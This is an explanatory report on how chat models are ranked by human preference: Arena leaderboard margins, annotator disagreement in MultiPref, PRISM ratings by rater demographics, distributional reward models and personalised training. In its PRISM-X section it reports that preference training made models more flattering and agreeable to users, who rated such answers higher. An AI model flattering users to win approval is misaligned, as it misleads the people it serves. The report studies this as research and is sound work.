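| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,502 ± 8 | 5,842 | 3 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,502 ± 5 | 22,920 | 3 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,030 | 4 |

The top ten models span only 26 points, so the first should get about 54% of the votes against the tenth. The expected split between first and second is 51 to 49. The four models that could be in first place would have shared it under the old rule.

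Two models whose intervals overlap may still differ in strength. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Muse Wonder by 15 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points (the square root of 10² + 6²), so Carbon is probably ahead even though their intervals touch. Carbon's 7-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon has a margin of about 11 points and could easily be due to chance.

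Ranks can also exaggerate change. In early September, Claude Fable 5 was first with 1,507 points, and the top ten models were within 15 points of each other, according to IT之家's table. By late November it had dropped to sixth, but its score had fallen by only three points, less than its margin of error. It lost most of those places to new models. Margins of error shrink as votes accumulate. Claude Fable 5.1's fell from ±11 in September, when it had 2,906 votes, to ±5 in November, when it had nearly eight times as many.

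Further down, the scores are even closer together. Claude Opus 4.8 (High) was 30th with 1,482 points, only 19 behind the model in tenth place. Someone choosing a model may care more about price than about gaps of this size. Arena highlights MiMo-V2.6-Pro as offering near-frontier performance at a tenth of the price. Its score of 1,481 implies that it would get 43% of the votes against Gemini 4 Carbon, counting each tie as half a vote. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, should get about 22% against the same model.

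The web development leaderboard separates its leading models more clearly than the text leaderboard does. Its top ten spanned 77 points in late November, which means the first model would get about 61% of the votes against the tenth. The spread may be wider because requests for working web pages expose more differences between models than ordinary chat questions do. Scores on the two leaderboards come from separate fits, so a model with 1,750 points in web development isn't necessarily better at that than at text chat.

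Arena normally waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and it marks a score as preliminary if it depends on votes cast before the model's public release. But a model with many votes overall may have few in a particular language or subject. On Arena's French leaderboard of 21 December 2025, a model from Baidu was first with 179 votes and a score of 1,503 ± 47. Its rank spread was 1 to 38, and 27 models could have been first. Sargent and colleagues noted that in October 2026 the leading model on the mathematics leaderboard had a rank spread of 1 to 29. A French speaker or a mathematician can use these lists to rule out weak models, but not to pick the best one.

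Sargent and colleagues propose narrowing such spreads with an LLM judge. The judge predicts which answers people would prefer on many prompts that nobody has voted on. The method compares these predictions with human votes where both exist, and uses the difference to correct the judge's bias. It gives less weight to predictions for pairs on which the judge is unreliable. This produced narrower intervals than human votes alone in experiments with real prompts and answers, and cut the cost of evaluation by up to 53% in simulations. The researchers also proved that, unless the judge is perfect, the platform must keep collecting human votes on randomly chosen pairs to get reliable scores.

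## MultiPref: four annotators on each comparison

Suppose model X wins 75% of its Arena battles against model Y, a lead of about 191 points. Users might split three to one in favor of X on every prompt, or they might all prefer X on three quarters of the prompts and all prefer Y on the rest. Only one person judges each Arena battle, so both cases produce the same win rate, score and margin of error.

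The difference matters to someone choosing between the models. If users agree on each prompt, the best choice depends on the task, and it makes sense to use Y for the kinds of request it wins. If users split on every prompt, the choice depends on whose taste one shares, whatever the task. Collecting more battles with one vote each would not distinguish the two cases, but a second vote on the same battles would, because two voters would always agree in the first case and only 62.5% of the time in the second (0.75² + 0.25²).

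In MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, two experts and two non-experts compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Each annotator chose the better answer or called a tie, and marked any preference as significant or slight. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) report in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that some of the prompts come from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's preference data, and that the answers come from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Feedback Forensics* that GPT-4 Turbo also judged each pair. They found that experts and non-experts favored much the same qualities in an answer.

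### How often annotators disagree

Most public preference datasets have either one annotator per comparison or a single label that merges several people's verdicts. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 had several annotators, but its original release left out the examples on which they disagreed most. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual verdicts from both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref and studied where annotators disagreed.

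They call preferences diverging when annotators prefer different answers and at least one has more than a slight preference, which was the case for about 39% of MultiPref pairs. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) counts every pair on which annotators prefer different answers, however slightly, and reports 46%. So on roughly one pair in fifteen, annotators preferred different answers but all their preferences were slight.

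Zhang and colleagues also measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Kappa is 0 when two annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. MultiPref's scale has five steps, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", so two opposite strong preferences count 16 times as much as two verdicts one step apart. MultiPref's kappa was 0.268, which means the average squared distance between two annotators' verdicts was about 73% of what it would have been if their verdicts were unrelated.

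Annotators agreed more in HelpSteer2, where preferences diverged on 24% of pairs and kappa was 0.389. The dataset has about 12,000 pairs, each rated by three to five annotators. They scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues derived preferences from the differences between scores, treating one point as slight and two or more as significant. The two percentages are hard to compare because a pair with more annotators has more chances of a split, but kappa, which is calculated from two annotators at a time, shows the same gap. Differences in the datasets' prompts, models or annotators could explain the gap.

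Even four annotators can miss a disagreement. If a quarter of all raters prefer answer B, four picked at random will all prefer A about 32% of the time. A larger panel would therefore probably have split on more than 39% of the pairs.

### Why annotators disagree

To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen examples of diverging preferences from each dataset and drew up ten categories.

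| Cause of disagreement | Example of a request | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear request | Pretend to be a PostgreSQL server | 20% | 22% |
| Formatting | Compare two styles of Chinese hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Two different refusals | A loaded question about Latinos and privilege | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
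| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | How to find a generator of a group of integers | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | Explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| One answer complies, one refuses | Plan a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | A sum typed in a jumble of letters and digits | 4% | 4% |

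On the question about jewelry, one model wrote 356 words on style, personal preference and other factors, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Neither answer is wrong, and a reader in a hurry could reasonably prefer the short one. The PostgreSQL request was ambiguous. One model described itself as a database server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

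The MultiPref percentages add up to 161% because one disagreement can have several causes. A longer answer often has more headings and lists, so annotators may be reacting to both length and formatting. Refusals add to the overlap because the categories cover both the reason for a refusal and the kind of answer it was compared with.

These figures are approximate. With 100 examples, the 38% figure has a margin of error of almost ten points, so length may be no more common a cause in HelpSteer2 than in MultiPref. Identifying causes also depends partly on judgment. When three of the researchers labelled 50 new examples from each dataset, their agreement on the exact set of causes had a kappa of just under 0.6.

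Errors contributed to only 14% of the MultiPref disagreements, and some of the errors were hard to spot. On the question about integers, one model recommended a method for factoring numbers and the other a method for listing primes, but neither method finds a generator by itself. An annotator who didn't know some number theory would have had to judge the answers on other grounds. Zhang and colleagues concluded that more than 75% of disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or how to read an unclear request, rather than mistakes by annotators.

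Unclear requests probably cause less disagreement on Arena, where users judge answers to their own prompts. MultiPref's annotators also often disagree about refusals, probably because some of the prompts come from an Anthropic collection designed to test harmful requests. But differences in taste over length and formatting should be just as common on Arena.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

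Zhang and colleagues worked out the causes of disagreement by reading the answers and did not ask the annotators to judge the same pairs again, so some splits may reflect choices the same person would have made differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so unreliable that the researchers left them out of their later tests. That study was small and concerned answers that draw on a chat model's memory of the user, so its figure can't simply be applied to MultiPref. But it supports leaving out pairs on which everyone's preference is slight, as Zhang and colleagues did.

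The usual datasets can't show how much of the disagreement comes from unstable judgments because, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out, they rarely have the same person rate the same answer twice. In PRISM, where this did happen, one participant gave an identical answer 87 points one time and 54 another.

People can also disagree about which answer is better while finding both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in Malaysia judge whether each of three answers to 107 prompts was acceptable. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the three people who judged them. Participants accepted about two thirds of all answers, and the same number of approvals given at random would have produced a figure of about 80%. The result is therefore little evidence of why people accepted an answer,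 but it shows how often picking one winner discards another answer that most judges found acceptable.

### Reward models and LLM judges on divided pairs

Developers often reduce several verdicts to a majority label before training a reward model, which makes a 3-to-1 vote look identical to a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, some with majority labels and some with every individual verdict. They tested the models on 500 held-out pairs and gave the same kinds of pairs to an LLM judge.

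| Annotators' verdicts on the pair | Pairs | Reward model's confidence, majority labels | Reward model's confidence, all verdicts | How often the LLM judge picked a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 127 | 79% | 67% | 73% |
| Most called it a tie | 141 | 66% | 58% | 43% |
| Diverging preferences | 178 | 80% | 66% | 74% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 74 | 82% | 69% | 76% |

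Confidence here is the average predicted probability that people prefer the answer with the higher reward, so it can't fall below 50%. The model trained on majority labels was as confident when people disagreed as when they agreed, and slightly more confident when they disagreed strongly. Training on every verdict lowered confidence on all pairs, but the model was still no less confident when people disagreed than when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the models were three or four percentage points less confident about pairs where people's preferences diverged.

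A chat model trained with such a reward model learns the majority's preference as firmly on divisive requests as on any others. If three in four people like long answers to a certain kind of question, the chat model will tend to write long answers for everyone, including those who don't like them.

Many automatic benchmarks use LLM judges, so the LLM judge's results matter for them too. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favored compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues then looked for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to evaluate responses to requests from real users. On 21 of the 50 prompts their method ranked most divisive, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. On six unclear prompts, one of the models asked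 the user what they meant, and its response lost on five of them. A developer with good reasons to make a model cautious or have it ask questions would get a lower score for doing so.

Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks of this kind. That would make the scores fairer to cautious models, but it would also leave out requests on which users want different things. Benchmarks could instead keep these prompts and report the split among annotators.

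### Predicting a range of rewards

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one number. If it gives two answers the same number, people may find them equally good, or half may strongly prefer one and half the other. Zhang and colleagues proposed predicting a normal distribution (a bell curve) for each answer instead, with a mean μ for its average appeal and a standard deviation σ for how much people differ about it. The difference between the rewards of A and B then has a mean of μ_A − μ_B and a standard deviation of

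√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. The researchers set ρ higher when more annotators called a tie, because people tend to judge similar answers alike.

The method counts this difference as a tie if it is less than 0.5 in either direction, a slight preference if it is 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference if it is 1.5 or more. Suppose A and B have the same mean. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of people will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two answers. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted verdicts match the annotators' as closely as possible.

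On MultiPref, the new model predicted individual annotators' preferences as well as an ordinary reward model, with 66% accuracy, and was better at detecting disagreement. Given one pair on which annotators diverged and one on which they did not, it ranked the diverging pair as more divisive about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. This is a real improvement, but far too small for the model to replace a panel of annotators. On HelpSteer2, a different version that predicted the full spread of scores from 1 to 5 reached 65%.

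MultiPref's distinction between slight and significant preferences is useful here. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) proved that votes that only name a winner can't determine both the means and the standard deviations, because doubling all of them would leave the predicted votes unchanged. Arena's votes have this limitation. To solve this, Fang and colleagues add two rough labels for each answer, showing whether it passes a low and a high standard of quality. With labels from an LLM judge, their MultiPref model scored 80% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, while the best model without the labels scored 76%. On a second test, PPE-P, it was no better than an ordinary model, at 58% to 59%.

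A bell curve also has only one peak, so it describes a group poorly if half its members love an answer and half dislike it. Halpern and colleagues instead train several reward models that can rank the same two answers differently. If annotators split three to one, reward models with three quarters of the total weight should score the majority's answer higher, and the rest should score the other answer higher. On new prompts, as few as two to four models reproduced the annotators' splits better than any single model that always picks one answer per comparison could.

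These groups of reward models can match how many people disagree without showing which people disagree. As Halpern and colleagues note, many different mixtures of people could produce the same splits. If annotators divide three to one on every prompt, the same quarter of the population may be outvoted each time, or everyone may be in the minority sometimes. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by following the same people across many comparisons.

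## PRISM: ratings linked to who the raters are

PRISM collects several conversations from each person and links their scores for chat models' answers to a profile of them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes the data collection and reports three case studies on what different people ask about, which models they prefer, and how the choice of raters affects everyone else.

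### A survey, then six conversations

In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and paid them £9 an hour. The participants first filled in a survey that asked for their age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion and country, and how often they used chat models. They also wrote a few sentences about their own values and a few about how an AI model should behave.

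The survey then asked people to rate how important various qualities were in a model, from 0 to 100. Most people agreed that factual accuracy, good writing and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and answers spread across the whole scale.

Of the 1,500 people, 1,396 went on to talk to the models. Kirk and colleagues asked each of them to hold six conversations, two of each type:

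- Unguided: anything the participant liked.
- Values guided: something important to the participant, such as work, religion or family.
- Controversy guided: something on which people in the participant's community, culture or country would disagree.

Participants picked the type of conversation and then wrote their own opening message. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered it. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The site recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people wouldn't try to match their earlier scores.

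The model with the highest score then continued the conversation. It wrote two answers to every further message, and the participant rated both. At the end, participants explained their choice by rating the winning first answer on several qualities and writing feedback. The 8,011 conversations contain 68,371 scored answers. Only the scores from the opening message can help rank the models, because every later pair came from a single model.

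### Turning slider scores into wins

To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues converted the scores into pairwise results, counting scores within five points of each other as a tie. A participant who scored four answers 82, 79, 55 and 20 would supply five wins and one tie from the six pairs. An Arena visitor who saw two of the same answers would supply one vote.

The ranking method, Pairwise Rank Centrality, uses a random walk between models. Each step picks another model at random and moves to it with a probability equal to that model's share of wins against the current one. A model's score is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run. If there are only two models and one wins 75% of comparisons, the walk spends 75% of its time on that model.

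The method is closely related to Arena's. If results follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the time spent on each model is proportional to its strength, w. The traffic from i to j is then proportional to

w_i × w_j / (w_i + w_j)

which is the same in both directions, so the shares stay constant.

Unlike a plain vote, a slider shows how strongly someone prefers an answer. Researchers can also turn scores into rankings, but not the reverse. Comparing scores only within one person's set of four removes the effect of generous and strict graders. However, converting the scores into pairwise results discards the strength of preference, since a lead of six points counts as much as a lead of sixty. The six results from one prompt also provide less information than six separate votes, because they come from one person and one question.

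Using a slider takes more thought than pressing a button, which probably makes the scores noisier. Kirk and colleagues wrote that it might have been better to collect rankings, or both rankings and ratings. Each conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which could also distort the scores. Someone who thought it would be fun to argue with an offensive model could give it the top score to keep it in the conversation.

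Letting PRISM participants write any prompt also makes their ratings harder to compare, because two people rarely see the same answer. In MultiPref, four people judge the same pair of answers. If older and younger PRISM participants score a model differently, they may have different tastes or may have asked it different things.

### Who took part

PRISM drew on a much wider group of raters than earlier projects of this kind. In one early Anthropic study, 28 people, all living in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback. PRISM includes samples from the US and the UK that roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers also recruited separately in other countries so that no single country would dominate.

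The participants were still far from representative of the world's population. They all did paid online tasks and spoke English, and about 99% of the text is in English. Half were under 35, 59% had a university degree and 65% were white. Some regional groups came mostly from one country. In the African group, 91 of the 118 people were born in South Africa, and 94% of the Middle Eastern group came from Israel. The Asian group had only 60 people.

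Kirk and colleagues told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, to keep length from deciding the ratings and to avoid tiring participants. Most models exceeded the limit, and the average answer had 89 words. That is still too short for a report or a working program, so PRISM provides little evidence about such tasks. The models date from 2023 and the researchers do not plan to add newer ones, so the data are now more useful for studying people's preferences than for choosing a model.

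### Who raises which topics

In their first case study, Kirk and colleagues asked whether different people talk to chat models about different things. A clustering program sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics and left the rest unassigned. The topics depended heavily on the type of conversation. Controversy conversations were often about abortion, gender or the Israel–Palestine conflict, while unguided ones tended towards recipes, travel and popular culture.

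Personal characteristics mattered less. The researchers tested for links between characteristics and topics, controlling for the type of conversation, and 11% of the links were statistically significant, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. Older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region.

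Most topics nevertheless drew a mix of participants. In 84% of small groups of very similar prompts, the participants were at least as diverse as a random selection. For instance, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. So differences in what people ask probably explain only part of the differences in how groups of people rate the models.

### How rankings move with the topic and the rater

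In its second case study, PRISM used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. It ranked the models on all these conversations, then on various subsets.

The models' ranking changed considerably with the topic. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but poorly in unguided ones, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Rankings also changed with the participants' region. Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants than overall. Llama 7B dropped seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa.

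The regional results are weaker evidence than they look. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people from the whole sample, the top ten models were hard to separate. The African group is about that size and the Asian group is smaller, so chance could account for much of a seven-place change in rank. Even if Mistral's rise is real, it mostly reflects South Africans' preferences. PaLM 2's fall in the US is more believable because it is based on about three times as many people.

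PRISM's ranking also differs from Arena's. Kirk and colleagues applied their method to Arena votes and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, while open models such as Zephyr did better. Topics are a likely reason, since two thirds of the PRISM conversations in this analysis were about values or controversies, while Arena users often ask for code. The raters and the short answers could also have contributed. Longer answers scored higher and refusals lower, but such traits explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

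A newer and much larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), gives better evidence on demographics. In it, 23,404 people in the US and the UK compared 28 models in pairs. Participants chose their own topics and had to exchange at least three messages with both models before judging. The study then measured how far each model's rank within a demographic group was from its overall rank.

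| Characteristic | Average change in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and did better with older people than younger ones.

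Some movement in the ranks is inevitable, because many lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. But random error can't easily explain why the ranks moved about twice as much with age as with ethnicity or politics, since the researchers had recruited groups of similar size. Older and younger people may still have asked the models different questions. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of raters matters.

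### Choosing a model for other people

A developer who relies on human ratings lets a small group decide which model everyone else will use. Kirk and colleagues simulated this in their third case study. They drew a group of participants at random and found the model the group rated highest on average. They then measured how well that model would suit a wider population, using the average score people gave it and how often it had the highest score in the opening round. They repeated this many times with groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with groups of 100 made up only of men, only of white people or only of people aged 45 and over.

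Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population less well. Groups drawn from one part of the population tended to pick models that served other people worse. In the US sample, for example, all-male groups did worse for the population than representative groups, which were at least as likely to pick a model that met any given minimum level of satisfaction.

Groups of 100 white Americans appeared to make slightly better choices for the US population as a whole than representative groups of the same size did, but their choices were worse for non-white participants. Most of the sample is white, so a gain for white participants can raise the average even when everyone else is worse off.

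The most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when it appeared beside three others, compared with 25% if all the models were equally popular. Kirk and colleagues concluded that a single model should not be expected to satisfy a whole population.

This 45% can't be compared with an Arena win rate, because a model has to beat three rivals at once to be the favorite. In the Bradley-Terry formula extended to four competitors, each model's chance of being the favorite is its share of their combined strength. If that formula holds and the three rivals are equally strong, a model that is the favorite 45% of the time would win about 71% of its contests against any one of them. The figure also doesn't show that 55% of people have a lasting preference for other models, since the same person may like one model's answer about religion and another's recipe.

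### When the same answer gets two scores

Some of the variation in PRISM comes from participants who score the same answer differently on different occasions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the data for cases in which one participant had rated an identical answer, from the same model and to the same prompt, more than once. They examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and the average gap was 35 points.

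One participant wrote "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a correct answer about burying a geocache 89 one time and 15 another. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the content gave people no plausible basis for a preference. In 14 others there were several reasonable ways to judge the answer, and the participant may have switched between them.

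These cases show that large inconsistencies occur, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for their differing scores and left out people who gave the same answer similar scores. Some of the cases may not be repeat judgments in the ordinary sense. After the opening round, PRISM showed two answers from one model, and these could be identical. One participant thanked a model for its advice and gave its polite reply both 100 and 50. If the two copies appeared side by side, the participant may have seen no reason to score the second one carefully.

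Ghafouri and colleagues also report that a typical PRISM participant gave clearly different scores on 56% of the similar prompts they had rated. The researchers matched prompts but not answers, so the 56% includes cases where a participant rightly scored a good answer higher than a bad one.

### What people say they want and what they reward

PRISM has both a survey and ratings, so researchers can check whether people reward the qualities they call important. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the survey answers and the reasons participants later gave for their choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined this question further using 29,347 ratings of first answers.

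Chen and colleagues began with features of the text that a program can count. For example, they used the number of numerals and names per 100 words as a proxy for factual content, and a varied vocabulary as a proxy for creativity. If people act on their stated priorities, those who put creativity first should reward a varied vocabulary more than other raters do. On average across seven qualities, the researchers found no detectable effect of this kind.

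The result changed when the researchers replaced the word counts with a measure of how creative, factual or safe other participants had found each model. People who cared more about a quality did then give somewhat higher scores to models with a good reputation for it. The effect vanished when the researchers deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities. So stated priorities are related to scores, and the word counts were probably poor measures of what people had in mind. But the effect was small. A typical difference in priorities, combined with a typical difference in reputation, corresponded to a difference of about one point out of 100, while the scores in a typical conversation spanned 52 points.

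Specific requests were more informative. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave less credit for length in their other conversations, and those who asked for longer answers gave more. This held even when Chen and colleagues used only feedback from earlier conversations. Developers deciding how long answers should be would do better to ask about length than about helpfulness.

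Knowing all this about a person hardly helps predict their choices. A model that treated everyone alike picked the higher-scoring of two answers 65.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues then tested how much adding each kind of personal information improved the predictions.

| Information added | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Written feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
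| Survey priorities, combined with features of the text | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with chat models | −0.55 |
| No personal information, but a better statistical method | +1.11 |

The demographic result is consistent with the finding that age groups rank models differently. Two large groups can differ modestly on average while people within each group vary so much that age is a poor predictor of a person's next choice.

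People seem to have lasting differences in taste, especially over response length. But when the researchers estimated each person's tastes separately from each half of their conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. The correlation was nearly as low in simulations with real differences of the size they had found. Six conversations are too few to reveal what one person likes, so the PRISM data can't show whether the same people are outvoted every time.

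### Personalised models, two years later

A more direct test is to build a model for each person and ask whether they prefer it. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the original participants in September 2025. Each compared four models without knowing which was which:

- Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with no further training.
- The same model trained on all the PRISM ratings pooled together.
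- The same model trained on the PRISM ratings with an adjustment for each participant.
- A Llama model that received a written description of the participant along with the prompt.

The pooled training made answers that people had preferred more likely and rejected ones less likely, without a separate reward model. The personalised version added a code for each participant before the prompt, as though it were ten extra words. Training adjusted the codes and the model together. Each code was a mixture of shared components, so ratings from one person could improve the answers for people with similar tastes.

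Participants typed one prompt, chose the best of the four answers, and then talked to all four models before rating and ranking them. They did this for the three original types of conversation and a new one about emotional wellbeing.

| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Final rating compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
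| No further training | 22.0% | n/a |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Pooled training produced about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. The personalised model's extra 1.5 points were statistically significant, but its lead in the final rankings was not. A few ratings from each person add little to what a model can learn from everyone's ratings, which fits what Chen and colleagues found.

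The written descriptions may have failed more because of these particular models than because of the approach. The models were small, the researchers had not tuned the instructions, and the answers were shorter than the other models', which explains much of the penalty. Larger commercial models may use such descriptions better.

As a side effect, both kinds of training made the models more flattering, more likely to agree with users and more like a friend, as judged by an LLM grader. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with these traits. The experiment lasted less than an hour on average, so it can't show whether people would still like such a model after months of use.

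When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% of participants agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although people may be inclined to agree with their own words. By then, the share who used chat models every day had risen from 5% to 32%.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could stand in for the participants by giving it each person's profile and having it play that person. Its combined rankings across all participants closely matched the human ones, though ranking only four models was not a demanding test. It was much worse at predicting individuals' preferences. When shown the conversations a participant had held, GPT-4o picked that person's favorite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it held its own conversations, it was right only 32% of the time, and it ranked the model listed first as best six times as often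 as the one listed last.

The model that participants rated highest was also the one they ranked first in only 69% of cases, even though they gave both judgments in the same session. No simulation could be expected to do much better than that, but GPT-4o fell far short. It also avoided subjects that real participants brought up, such as abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict.

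## Which qualities of an answer win votes

Most PRISM participants said factual accuracy was important to them. But people often ask chat models about things they don't know, so they may not notice when an answer is wrong. If voters miss many mistakes, a model could do well on Arena with answers that sound right but aren't.

### Experts check the crowd's votes

Chiang and colleagues had experts rejudge a random sample of 160 early Arena battles in which GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, faced either Llama-2-13b or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley, saw the answers without the models' names, checked the facts with a search engine and other sources, and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

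| | Against Llama-2-13b | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate according to the crowd | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate according to each expert | 89% and 87% | 83% and 89% |
| How often the crowd agreed with each expert | 73% and 78% | 74% and 83% |
| How often the two experts agreed | 90% | 79% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They thought the experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts with no single right answer. They attributed the crowd's higher rate of disagreement with the experts mainly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

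The agreement rates are inflated because the crowd and the experts all preferred GPT-4-Turbo most of the time. If one judge picks it in 81% of battles and another in 89%, they will agree about 75% of the time even if their choices are otherwise unrelated. The crowd and the first expert agreed on 73% of the Llama battles, which is no better than chance. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles, the crowd agreed with the experts 74% and 83% of the time, compared with the 67% and 71% expected by chance. (These chance rates assume that no verdict was a tie.) The crowd and the experts clearly favored the same model overall, but the evidence that they favored the same answer in a particular battle is much weaker.

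The crowd's win rates were also closer to 50% than the experts'. Careless voting could produce this pattern. Suppose that 18% of voters clicked at random and the rest judged as the experts did, giving GPT-4-Turbo 88% against Llama-2-13b. Its overall win rate would then be

0.82 × 88% + 0.18 × 50% ≈ 81%

which matches the crowd's figure. The GPT-3.5-Turbo battles would require about 27% random votes.

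Overlooked errors could have the same effect, since they help whichever model makes more of them. The win rates are consistent with both explanations, but the agreement rates suggest that random clicks are not the only cause. If 18% of votes were random, the crowd should have agreed with an expert on about 83% of the Llama battles, but the average was 75%. Some voters may also have had good reasons to disagree, because they had written the prompts and knew what they wanted. The sample is too small to settle the matter, and chance alone might explain a gap of six to eight points in win rate.

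### Preferred models and accurate models

In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). This was a much larger check, covering about 130,000 text battles. Software split each answer into claims and kept those that someone could verify on the web, such as the US president's age, while leaving out opinions, such as a judgment of the president's performance. AI search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true, and the answer with the higher average probability won the factual comparison.

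About 76% of the battles contained at least one checkable claim. Answers averaged five such claims, and 87% of all claims were true. If errors were spread evenly, about half of the answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵). Errors probably cluster in certain answers, so the real share is likely lower, but voters must still come across false claims regularly.

Models that people preferred were only slightly more accurate than others. Anthropic's models generally did better with voters, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply as Arena gave more weight to facts. Nearly every developer's models rose in voters' ratings over time, but only OpenAI's also improved steadily in accuracy.

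A weak link between the two scores doesn't prove that voters overlook errors. An answer with 18 true claims and two false ones scores 90%, while an answer with a single true claim scores 100%, but a reader could learn more from the first and reasonably vote for it. The audit also compares models' overall scores, so it can't show whether voters who saw a false claim voted against the answer containing it.

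In the combined ranking, fact-checking has a default weight of 25%. If only one answer makes checkable claims, that answer ties when its claims are mostly true and loses when they are mostly false. A model that never made checkable claims would therefore score well on fact-checking, but Arena relies on the human votes to keep it from the top. Visitors have to turn this ranking on, so the main leaderboard still depends on votes alone.

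### Measuring one trait at a time

Findeis and colleagues looked for patterns in individual votes from MultiPref, PRISM and 10,000 English-language Arena battles from June to August 2024. They used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare the two answers in each pair on 40 traits, such as politeness, confidence and factual correctness. For each trait, the judge picked the answer that showed more of it, or neither if they didn't differ. The researchers then checked how often people had preferred the answer with more of the trait.

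They summarize the result in a measure called strength:

strength = kappa × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the answers differ on the trait. Kappa here measures agreement between people's choices and the judge's. The judge gets the answers in random order, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one.

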